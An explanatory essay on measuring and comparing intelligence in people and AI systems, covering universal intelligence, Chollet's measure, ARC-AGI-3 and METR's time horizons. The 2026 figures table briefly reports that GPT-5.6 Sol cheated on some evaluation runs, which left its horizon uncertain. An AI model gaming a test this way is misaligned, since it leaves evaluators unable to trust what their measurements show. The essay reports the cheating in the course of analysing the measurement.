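Finding a general factor among people and another among AI models would not be enough to make the two comparable. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models and a small group of people versions of three psychological tests, and found that the models and the people had trouble with different things.

In one test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid boxes already known to be empty. Eleven people scored an average of 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their earlier moves. The models always had the record, but several scored close to zero on the hardest version when the boxes appeared only as a picture. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when a written description accompanied the picture. In a pattern-completion test, symbols were harder than pictures for people, but pictures were mostly harder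 for the models.

People were limited by memory, and a sheet of paper nearly removed that limit. The models already had the equivalent of the paper but needed a description of the picture. So even where people and models could reach the same score, they would need different additional resources to do so. Only two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had difficulty with the same versions of the tests as people did.

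Suppose the people who are best with pictures are also the best with symbols, and the same is true of AI models. Each group then has a general factor. But if people are better with pictures on the whole and models are better with symbols, pooling the two groups could make the correlation between the tests disappear or turn negative. Each group's general factor would still rank its own members, but neither would show whether a particular person ranks above a particular model.

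## Formal definitions of intelligence that count resources

Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted to compare people with machines, so in *Universal Intelligence* they looked for a definition of intelligence that needs no comparison group and could apply to people, dogs, flies and robots. Their definition ignores the resources that thinking uses, and several later definitions try to correct this.

### Universal intelligence

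Legg and Hutter's definition treats behaviour as a series of exchanges in which an agent acts and its environment returns an observation and a reward. *Measuring universal intelligence*, by Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, gives the example of a chimpanzee that sees a ball in one of three cells and can press one of three buttons. It gets a banana whenever it presses the button that matches the cell. The environment includes both the rule for placing the ball and the rule for handing out bananas.

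As Schaul and colleagues present it, the universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V_μ(π), summed over every computable environment μ.

V_μ(π) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, on a scale with a fixed maximum. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. The weights must be unequal because there are infinitely many environments, and equal weights could not add up to a finite total. Favouring simple environments also means that the definition is not subject to the no free lunch theorem, under which all methods perform equally well on average.

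AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had described earlier, gets the highest possible score. No computer can calculate K(μ) for every environment or run AIXI, so the definition can't serve directly as a test.

The bigger problem for comparing Agnes with Bruno is that the measure ignores how much computation an agent uses. Schaul and colleagues point out that two agents that choose the same actions get the same score, even if one needs infinitely more computation and so would never act in practice. Agnes and Bruno would therefore get the same score if they both won the vote.

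### Dividing by the cost

An obvious remedy is to divide what an agent achieves by what it spends. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel did this in 2010 with a measure called efficient pragmatic general intelligence, which also gives more weight to the goals and environments that matter in practice. Two years earlier, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested dividing "optimisation power" by the resources used. To find the optimisation power, one ranks all possible outcomes by how much the agent would like them, then calculates

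optimisation power = −log₂(share of possible outcomes at least as good as the one achieved).

If Agnes spends four hours finding a plan that is among the best one in a million, she achieves about 20 bits, or 5 bits an hour. Someone who glances at the options for one second and picks one from the better half achieves only 1 bit, but that is 3,600 bits an hour, which would make them 720 times as intelligent as Agnes. Yet an hour of such glances would not produce a plan as good as hers, because each glance starts over.

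Schaul and colleagues consider this approach "seriously flawed" for much the same reason. A "hyperactive" agent can act randomly at enormous speed, and even a tiny reward looks impressive when divided by the tiny amount of resources used. A chimpanzee that hasn't noticed that the ball matters, and presses buttons at random once a second, gets about 20 bananas a minute. Another that looks for the ball first, and so presses the right button every five seconds, gets only 12.

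The exchange rate between two minds avoids this problem because it compares the resources each needs to reach the same result. Someone who glances for a second never produces a one-in-a-million plan, or does so only after a very long run of luck, so they need enormous resources to reach that result. But each task and level of quality has its own exchange rate, and a single number requires some way of combining them.

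### Fixing the budget

The alternative is to give every agent the same budget and score what it achieves. Schaul and colleagues propose a total time limit, preferably measured in processor instructions so that faster hardware brings no advantage. The agent divides this time between an unscored learning phase and a scored evaluation phase. It decides when to switch and can't switch back.

The separate phases avoid two problems. Scoring every attempt would penalise exploration, and scoring only improvement would reward an agent for doing badly on purpose at the start. The phases also let very different minds use the same budget in their own way. One that relies on reasoning can skip the learning phase, while another can spend nearly all its time practising. The score is the average reward per completed attempt, so the frantic chimpanzee scores a third of a banana and the careful one a whole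 banana.

The ranking now depends on the size of the budget. With ten minutes, only Bruno wins the vote, but with five hours, both he and Agnes do. Schaul and colleagues suggest testing half of the environments with a basic budget, a quarter with twice as much, an eighth with four times as much, and so on. If the basic budget is ten minutes, Agnes, who needs 250 minutes, has enough time in only one environment in 32. If it is five hours, she always has enough. The scheme gives a definite answer, but somebody still has to choose the basic budget.

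Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that an examiner could give to very slow and very fast minds without knowing their speed beforehand. The examiner could stop their "anytime test" at any point and get an approximate score, which would become more accurate the longer the test ran. The test adapts to the examinee to avoid wasting time on problems that are too hard or too easy. Some versions take the examinee's speed into account and others don't, which leaves open whether a slow mind that always succeeds is less intelligent than a quick one.

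They also want environments to be balanced, so that random behaviour earns nothing on average. A chimpanzee that guesses presses the wrong button twice as often as the right one, so its game would be balanced if it lost half a banana for each wrong press. The frantic chimpanzee would then average nothing at any speed. But balance doesn't help much against an agent that thinks little and does slightly better than chance. If the score added up rewards over time, a chimpanzee that was right 40 per cent of the time and pressed three times a second would collect 18 bananas a minute, compared with 12 for the careful one.

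The C-test, an earlier test from the same line of research, asked for the next letter in a series. It graded each series by Levin's Kt, which counts a program's running time as well as its length. The series a, d, g, j (next letter m) has a difficulty of 9, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x (next letter g) has a difficulty of 12. People's scores correlated strongly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. But Dowe and a colleague later showed that a specialised program could do reasonably well on some IQ tests, which confirmed that the C-test was too narrow to measure intelligence as a whole.

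### Charging for experience instead of time

François Chollet's measure charges for a different resource. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed. Roughly, each task contributes

value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience),

and the measure averages this over a chosen range of tasks.

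Chollet measures prior knowledge and experience relative to the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. Suppose that this program is 1,000 bits long and that a system's initial knowledge supplies 200 of them, so its prior knowledge is 0.2. During practice, it receives 300 bits of new, relevant information, so its experience is 0.3. A slower learner that starts with the same knowledge might need 600 bits, because information it fails to absorb still counts as new when it appears again.

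Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the system can't get from its initial knowledge and the simplest method that worked during practice. If it is 0.5 for both learners, and value and skill are both 1, the faster learner scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1 and the slower one 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.6), or about 0.63. If the test requires only the method that worked during practice, as when someone persuades the same colleague of the same thing twice, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score, however well the system does.

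This could reverse the order of Agnes and Bruno. The measure counts Bruno's thousands of earlier conversations against him but does not count Agnes's four hours of thought. If she has had far fewer useful conversations and still wins the vote, she may rank as the more intelligent. Chollet acknowledges that a measure could also account for computation, time, energy or risk. He leaves them out because he thinks efficient use of information is the most useful target for AI research at present.

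Chollet also rejects a single absolute scale. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route, even though the two problems look almost the same. He concludes that a measure of intelligence needs a stated range of tasks, and he recommends the range that matters to people. He acknowledges that the value he assigns to each task is subjective.

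### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's formula can't serve directly as a test either, since it relies on the lengths of shortest programs. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, puts part of the idea into practice. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 games are public, 55 are for the organisers' own evaluations and 55 are for competitions. The games avoid language and learned facts, and assume only basic ideas such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

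The test charges for actions. *VISTA* (2026) gives the formula for each completed level as

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²),

where a is the number of actions the system takes and h is the median number among people who completed the level on their first try at the game. A system that uses twice as many actions as people gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that uses ten times as many gets 1 per cent. An unfinished level scores zero. The human figure leaves out anyone who gave up on a level, so it describes successful players and not people in general.

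When ARC-AGI-3 came out, The Decoder reported that every leading AI model scored below 1 per cent. By the middle of the year, The Decoder reported a record of 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5, up from 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with similar settings, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many per level on average. If experience is measured by the number of actions taken, the best AI models now learn unfamiliar games more efficiently than people do.

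But the scores depend heavily on how the model keeps track of what it has done. In the standard set-up, it can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other set-up lets it use its developer's features for keeping earlier reasoning and condensing long records. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *Results* and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, with those for GPT-6 Astra.

| Model (2026) | Notes only | Developer's memory features |
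|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 ranks above GPT-6.2 Astra when both models have only notes, but below it when both use their developers' memory features. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. Memory also saved computation. On games that GPT-6 Astra solved both with and without the memory features, it processed 49 per cent less text with them. Memory is therefore a resource that can change how models rank, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count it.

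The score doesn't count thinking between moves either. ARC Prize puts the cost of Astra's 99.9 per cent score at $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. Human players cost $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed, so Astra cost about 19 times as much as a person who finished the game. ARC Prize also calculates that the electricity to power a human brain for the same time would cost 0.067 cents per game. Astra cost about half a million times that, but the comparison is unfair because Astra's price covers much more than electricity. An employer deciding whom to hire would compare that price with the wage, while someone interested in the efficiency of brains and chips would compare the energy each uses.

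Longer reasoning can reduce the total cost. In the standard set-up, Astra scored 62.7 per cent for $26,098 at its highest level of reasoning and 38.6 per cent for $48,090 at a medium level. Presumably the extra reasoning helped it avoid many wasted moves.

The competition for outside teams fixes the budget instead. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard using one graphics processor for nine hours, with no internet access. The games and surrounding software were different from those used for Astra's score with notes only, so comparing the two scores doesn't show which system is more intelligent, even though this one looks better.

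Prior knowledge is harder to account for. Chollet's formula puts it in the denominator, but the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 are only an attempt to make it irrelevant. If a developer trained a model on thousands of similar puzzles, the model would need fewer actions and its score would make it look like a fast learner. People who have played many video games have the same advantage on a smaller scale. Social skill also has a weight of zero in the score, because none of the games require persuading anyone.

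### Comparing a mind with blind chance

A more recent proposal compares every searcher with pure luck. Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, define

search efficiency = log₁₀(cost of blind search / cost of the agent's search).

The Levin cited here is the biologist Michael Levin, not the Levin of universal search. A score of 0 means the agent does no better than a random search, and each extra point means it is ten times as efficient. Efficiency can be measured in time, energy or any other resource that both searches use. The definition can apply to a single cell because it doesn't require a brain.

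Chis-Ciure and Levin's first example is an amoeba that follows a chemical trail to food ten cell lengths away, which takes about 100 seconds. From measurements of how amoebas wander when there is no trail, they estimate that a random walk would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. The amoeba is therefore 150 to 200 times as efficient as a random walk, which gives it a score of about 2.2 or 2.3. Another common formula for random walks halves the estimate and lowers the score by only 0.3. The result is fairly secure because everyone can agree on what it means for an amoeba to wander at random.

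The other example is a flatworm whose head disintegrates in water containing barium. Over 37 days, the worm grows a new head that tolerates barium. In the new head, about 2,700 genes are noticeably more or less active than before. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm had to find the right combination of ten of these genes, which gives about 5.6 × 10^27 possibilities. If 100,000 cells each tried one combination every 30 hours, they would need about 6 × 10^27 seconds to try them all. The worm took about 3.2 million seconds, so its score is about 21.

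The paper uses ten as a cautious figure for the number of genes, but nobody has shown that this is the correct number. The score depends almost entirely on it. The table repeats the paper's calculation with other numbers of genes.

| Genes that must change together | Possible combinations | Search efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 million | 0.1 |
| 3 | 3.3 billion | 3.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 8.6 |
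| 10 | 5.6 × 10^27 | 21.3 |
| 20 | 1.6 × 10^50 | 43.7 |

If the worm needs only two genes, blind search would take about 45 days and the worm does hardly better than chance. If it needs 20, it beats chance by a factor of more than 10^43. The score depends just as much on which genes count as candidates. It rises from 21 to 38 if ten genes are chosen from all 138,026 that the researchers examined instead of from the 2,700 that changed. If a million different combinations would have worked equally well, the score falls by 6.

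The calculation also assumes that the worm gets no sign of progress until all ten genes are right. If each correct change instead made the cells slightly healthier, the worm could use 100,000 cells to test all 2,700 genes separately in one 30-hour round and keep the best change. Ten rounds of this very simple method would take 12 and a half days, about a third of the time that the worm actually took.

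Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that the choice of search space changes the score, but argue that researchers must at least state their assumptions to use the measure. That is a real advantage over vague claims that cells are intelligent. But they hope to place amoebas, flatworms and vertebrate brains on the same axis, and the flatworm shows how difficult that would be. Its score of 21, against the amoeba's 2, may reflect the number of gene combinations more than any difference between the two organisms.

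The difficulty mostly disappears when two minds face the same task. If they have the same search space, the cost of blind search cancels out:

Bruno's search efficiency − Agnes's search efficiency = log₁₀(T_A / T_B) = log₁₀ 25 ≈ 1.4.

This is the logarithm of the exchange rate, so the comparison with chance adds no new information within one task. Across tasks, where a common scale would be most useful, the result depends on how someone defines the space of options.

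### Two choices in every measure

All these definitions require a weight for each task and each resource. The weights are explicit in some definitions and implied by omissions in others.

| Measure | How much a task counts | What resources cost |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Half as much for each extra bit of description | Nothing |
| Achievement divided by cost | Depends on the version | In proportion to the amount used |
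| Fixed budget | Depends on which tasks the tester samples | Nothing up to the limit, and no more available after it |
| Chollet's measure | Whatever value the tester gives it | Knowledge and experience count, but computation is free |
| ARC-AGI-3 | More for later levels of a game | Extra actions reduce the score steeply, but thinking is free |
| Search efficiency | One task at a time | Whichever cost the researcher measures |

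Small changes to how a score weights levels or penalises extra actions can reverse a ranking. ARC-AGI-3 gives the first level of a game a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2, and so on. Suppose a quick system completes the first three levels of a five-level game with as many actions as people need, then gets stuck. A thorough system completes all five but uses twice as many actions as people need. The table gives their scores under the real rule, which squares the ratio of actions, and under a milder rule that doesn't, each with two ways of weighting the levels.

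| Rule for actions | Weighting of levels | Quick system | Thorough system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared (h/a)² | Later levels count more | 40% | 25% |
| Squared (h/a)² | All levels count equally | 60% | 25% |
| Not squared (h/a) | Later levels count more | 40% | 50% |
| Not squared (h/a) | All levels count equally | 60% | 50% |

The quick system wins in three of the four cases, including the official one. The thorough system wins only if wasted actions matter a little less and the early levels don't count for more. Neither rule is wrong, because extra actions should matter a lot to someone exploring a minefield but need not matter at all to someone playing a game at home.

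The weights in universal intelligence depend on an arbitrary choice, even though K(μ) is defined mathematically. K(μ) is the length of a program, which depends on the language the program is written in, so the definition needs a reference machine, an ideal computer that fixes the language. Suppose one machine can describe the chimpanzee's game in 10 bits and a bargaining game in 13. The chimpanzee's game then counts eight times as much. On another machine, which might have built-in commands for offers and promises, the lengths could be reversed, and bargaining would count eight times as much. If Agnes is better at the first game and Bruno at the second, the choice of machine could determine which of them has the higher universal intelligence.

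As with the search for programs, changing the machine alters every length by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for long descriptions. But universal intelligence gives most weight to the shortest descriptions, and a difference of 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe note that this fixed bound may matter a great deal for small environments. Their definition gives complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter's, which is another choice that can't be settled by mathematics.

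In 2015 Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved that for any behaviour a computer can produce, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as one likes. On such a machine, the shortest programs describe environments that reward exactly that behaviour and punish any departure from it. An AIXI agent that is perfect under one machine can also score close to zero under another. Leike and Hutter concluded that universal intelligence, a measure Hutter had helped to invent, is entirely subjective.

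Such machines are contrived, and most people would prefer one without an elaborate set of built-in rewards for doing nothing. But that preference relies on a standard of simplicity, which again depends on a language. Two sensible people could also choose different ordinary programming languages and disagree about close cases.

If one agent scores higher than another in every environment, it ranks higher whichever reference machine is used. If it also uses no more of any resource than the other agent, it ranks higher however the resources are weighted. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor the people who played the same games meet this resource condition, because Astra needed fewer actions but cost more money.

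## Human working time as a yardstick for AI systems

Some AI researchers measure what AI systems can do by how long people need for the same tasks. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo (2023) treats artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a sliding scale rather than a yes-or-no question. He calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task.

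A one-second AGI would beat experts at recognising objects or answering trivia questions. A one-hour AGI would beat them at sitting exams and giving therapy, a one-day AGI at negotiating business deals, and a one-month AGI at founding a company. The scale stops at about a year because Ngo thinks longer projects almost always divide into shorter ones. One reader objected that learning surgery or higher mathematics takes longer than a year. Carroll's definition of aptitude includes this learning time, but Ngo's scale does not.

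The limit t applies only to the people. A one-hour AGI might take a minute or a week to do work that takes an expert an hour, and it can run as one copy or a thousand. This makes t different from an exchange rate, which counts the resources both minds use. Ngo mostly leaves the machine's time and number of copies open because he expects that a system able to do a task will nearly always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power.

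Ngo extends the scale to groups. A (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n people working together for time t, and by "superintelligence" he usually means a (one year, eight billion)-AGI. A reader pointed out that nobody could run this comparison, because it would require getting eight billion people to work together for a year. Time and people are also not interchangeable, since part of a task like Agnes's can't be split among helpers.

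The definition requires a system to match experts on most tasks, but not all. Another reader asked how to classify a system that is a one-second AGI at some tasks and a one-day AGI at others. The reply was to use the time t at which it reaches expert level on most tasks. A system that can match a day of expert work in six fields out of ten, but only a second of it in the other four, is therefore a one-day AGI, even if persuasion is one of the four.

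### What an expert can do in one second

In the comments on Ngo's post, Steven Byrnes objected that an expert can draw on years of learning in one second. For example, the physicist Edward Witten could instantly answer questions about string theory that were far beyond the AI models of 2023. Byrnes suggested that the human in the comparison should start with only the knowledge that appears many times on the internet.

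Ngo thought that such questions were cherry-picked. Byrnes replied that Witten could pose a question that no AI could answer, and then answer it himself. Ngo said that an AI could likewise pose a question that no human could answer in one second. Byrnes considered the one-second limit unfair, because the AI of the time would fail Witten's question even if it had a thousand years. Ngo said that the framework was meant to compare an AI with any amount of time to a person with a limited amount.

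Byrnes is right that t leaves out part of the effort the human has put in, just as Bruno's ten minutes leave out his thousands of earlier conversations. But Byrnes's remedy would remove much of what makes someone an expert. Stating how much the person already knows, along with how long they have, would make more sense.

They also disagreed about tasks that take people equally long. Byrnes had spent a month or two working out the design principles of an unusual lidar, a sensor that measures distance with a laser. He thought AI would soon be able to summarise a 10,000-page book, which takes a person about a month, but that a month of original lidar research was "forever beyond" large language models. Ngo agreed that AI would not become capable of all month-long tasks at once, but he expected those abilities to arrive closer together than one would predict without his framework. He added that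 it would be much longer before AI could write a better summary than an expert who had spent a month on the book.

"Forever" now looks too strong, since AI agents have solved the Navier–Stokes problem. How much tasks of equal length differ is still an open question, and answering it requires measurements.

### How to measure a time horizon

In March 2025 METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, introduced the best-known measure of this kind, the time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. It is not how long the system can work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

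METR starts with self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do them as quickly as possible. It then defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for only the successful attempts. If three engineers succeed in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the length is the cube root of 30 × 60 × 120, which is 60 minutes.

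An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write as

log odds of success = α − β × log₂(t),

where t is the human time, α describes the AI, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At 50 per cent the log odds are zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

Suppose that an AI attempts five tasks of each length, which makes 30 runs per length. These results are invented.

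| Time people take | Successes in 30 runs | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 24 | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 30 minutes | 20 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 60 minutes | 15 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 120 minutes | 10 | 33% | 1 to 2 |
| 240 minutes | 6 | 20% | 1 to 4 |

Each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, so β is about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). The 50 per cent horizon is 60 minutes and the 80 per cent horizon is 15 minutes. If the same curve held for very short tasks, the 99 per cent horizon would be 36 seconds. The 50 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide for an employer who needs work to be right nearly every time.

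Like the constant-ratio grade, the formula has no term for how well a particular mind suits a particular task, although α measures the AI's likelihood of success rather than its speed.

An AI's success on a task seems to depend on more than how long the task takes people. METR reports that GPT-5, with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian analysed 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks and found that all of an AI's runs on a task ended the same way in 83 per cent of cases. A model based only on length would predict about 60 per cent. Part of the difference arises because some tasks are harder for every AI than you would expect from their length. But Nguyen and Fithian also had to allow for particular AIs finding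 particular tasks easier or harder, as one would expect if AIs have specialised abilities.

The ranking of two AIs can also depend on the chosen success rate. METR's usual method fits a separate β to each AI, so their curves can cross. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives 50 per cent horizons of 110 minutes for Grok 4 and 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3. But Grok 4 falls behind o3 at 80 per cent, where o3's horizon of 20 minutes was the joint longest before GPT-5.

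If every AI has the same β, their curves don't cross, and one AI's horizon is the same multiple of another's at every success rate. Nguyen and Fithian found that this simpler version predicted new results better than METR's usual method on 11 of 12 measures. A single number per AI therefore works fairly well within software tasks.

That number has uneven units, though. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AIs. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size, unlike the Celsius scale. A horizon can still rank AIs, but statements about how much better one AI is than another need more care.

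### The figures for 2026

| AI model | 50% time horizon | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | about 12 hours | 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours | how to score runs in which the model cheated |
| GPT-6 Astra, November 2026 | about a working week | few people have done such long tasks under test conditions |

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figure for Opus 4.6. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but less than two months later she decided this was much too conservative. She explains that the interval is so wide because the model could do most of the tasks, and because METR had often estimated the human times for the longest ones instead of measuring them. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*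 reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. It also reports the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, none of which METR regarded as reliable.

METR changed its methods twice in 2026. In January it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and METR (2026) acknowledged that this slightly changed the quantity it was estimating. In November it published a larger update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), with much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports the time horizon for GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which amounts to tenfold growth in a year. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew a little over threefold in a year.

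The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time never changes by more than 10 per cent. But if the human times were all off by the typical difference between two people, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 40 hours could really be 17 or 92.

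Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. As with the chess masters, leaving out the people who fail makes the task look quicker than it is. But METR's human times are probably too long in another respect, because the people it pays are new to the project, like new hires or freelancers, as METR itself notes. Someone who already knew the code would be faster, for much the same reason that Witten can answer in a second.

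### One horizon for every kind of work?

METR has also measured horizons outside software and found similar exponential growth, though the starting levels differed between fields. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. If the range were a factor of 1,000, an AI with a horizon of 40 hours in its best field would have a horizon of 2.4 minutes in its worst.

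Differences between fields would matter less for a single measure if horizons in all fields doubled at the same rate. The ratios between their horizons would stay fixed, so one number for the AI would be enough to work out the rest. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the recent speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Answers in both are easy to check automatically, so developers can train models on them by trial and error. If other fields have not sped up as much, the differences between horizons are growing.

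A horizon may mean little for some kinds of work, because the method requires that tasks that take people longer also be harder for the AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study in which the time people needed for tasks about videos was only weakly related to whether AIs succeeded. Matthias Mertens and colleagues found a similarly weak relation across a broad range of tasks from the labour market. A model that can write software for days may still get wrong a question about a picture that a person can answer in two seconds.

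Models' results on the judgement tasks in METR's November update also suggest that their abilities are uneven. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose describing each model with a profile of its uneven abilities.

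### OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finished real research tasks without human help, grouping the tasks by how long they would take a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
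| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the kind of work. From 1 August to 18 October, it was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. EconoTimes gives no task lengths for these figures, so they don't show whether agents are better at one kind of work than the other when tasks take the same time, and checking on a training run may be a shorter job.

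In October, the odds of success fell by a factor of about 1.6 each time task length doubled from one band to the next. The odds for monitoring were about 11 times those for writing code. By a rough calculation, length alone would explain that difference only if the coding tasks were about 39 times as long as the monitoring tasks, which is more than five doublings. If monitoring took a person ten minutes, the coding would have to take six and a half hours. Such a large gap is possible, but it seems more likely that the kind of work also made a difference.

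OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. The increase since March understates the agents' progress if researchers assigned harder tasks as the agents improved, and overstates it if they learned to choose tasks that agents do well.

These success rates are strikingly low given a horizon of a working week. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80 per cent horizons for matched models, and finds that estimates based on METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that the benchmarks badly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. They probably do exaggerate it, since METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. But the exact ratios are uncertain, because Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from an index of other benchmarks.

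The 80 per cent horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete as stated. In the invented example above, the horizon would fall from 15 minutes to less than four if 15 per cent of tasks at every length were impossible, because the AI would have to succeed on 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. METR removes flawed tasks from its tests, but a researcher may not discover that a request was impossible until the agent has failed.

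### Timing a negotiation

METR's main time horizon gives little information about social skill, because so few of its tasks involve other people. Ngo places therapy at an hour and negotiation at a day, but only by judging how long people spend on them. Measuring this would require timing people, repeating the task and scoring the result, all of which are harder for therapy or negotiation than for software.

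The geometric mean of Bruno's 10 minutes and Agnes's 250 is 50 minutes, which is far from both of their times. Engineers differ in speed too, but the length of a social task often has little to do with how hard it is. Therapy sessions last an hour because that is the standard appointment length, and a negotiation can take a week because the other side is waiting for its lawyers. A two-minute apology may be harder than either. Human time could therefore be a poor guide to whether an AI will succeed at social tasks, as with the video tasks.

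METR can give an agent six fresh attempts at a programming task. If the task is to persuade a colleague to accept extra work for their team, the colleague would remember the first conversation. Testers could use six different colleagues, but it would then be hard to tell whether an attempt failed because the argument was weak or because the listener was stubborn. An actor could pretend to forget, but wouldn't have a team that has to do the extra work.

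Scoring is difficult because the result that matters may appear months later. A computer can record that a colleague voted for a change, but not whether she will still support it when her team complains. Luck also affects the result. One of Ngo's readers pointed out that every successful company depended on a particular product, market and moment, so an AI could do better work than human founders and still fail.

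Short conversations with strangers would be easier to measure, because the political persuasion experiments already averaged out much of the luck and individual stubbornness over thousands of people. To find a time horizon, researchers would also have to time skilled human persuaders on the same issues, and include both listeners who take ten minutes to persuade and listeners who take an hour. But the persuaders might use the same argument in both cases, so that the longer task differed only in who was listening.

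## What a single measure would imply for comparing minds

Suppose Agnes needs 2 hours for a proof, 20 for a difficult negotiation and 5 for planning a delivery route. Bruno does the same tasks equally well in 4, 5 and 10 hours. Agnes is twice as fast at proofs and routes, but Bruno is four times as fast at negotiating. Which of them is ahead overall depends on how we combine the three times.

| Combining rule | Agnes | Bruno | Who is ahead |
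|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks won | 2 | 1 | Agnes |
| Total time | 27 hours | 19 hours | Bruno |
| Geometric mean of the times | 5.8 hours | 5.8 hours | Neither |
| Slowest task | 20 hours | 10 hours | Bruno |
| Fastest task | 2 hours | 4 hours | Agnes |
| Average speed (tasks per hour) | 0.25 | 0.18 | Agnes |

Each rule suits a different purpose. An employer who needs every task done once should look at total time. An employer who wants equal hours spent on each kind of work should look at average speed, because Agnes would finish more tasks in those hours. If each task has a 12-hour deadline, only the slowest task matters, and only Bruno meets the deadline.

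AI researchers usually average a system's results, though Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, also describes scoring systems by their worst or best result. He warns that averages need comparable units, since a task scored from 0 to 10,000 will outweigh one scored from 0 to 1. Agnes and Bruno's times are all in hours, but Bruno's 15-hour advantage in the negotiation still outweighs Agnes's advantages of 2 and 5 hours elsewhere.

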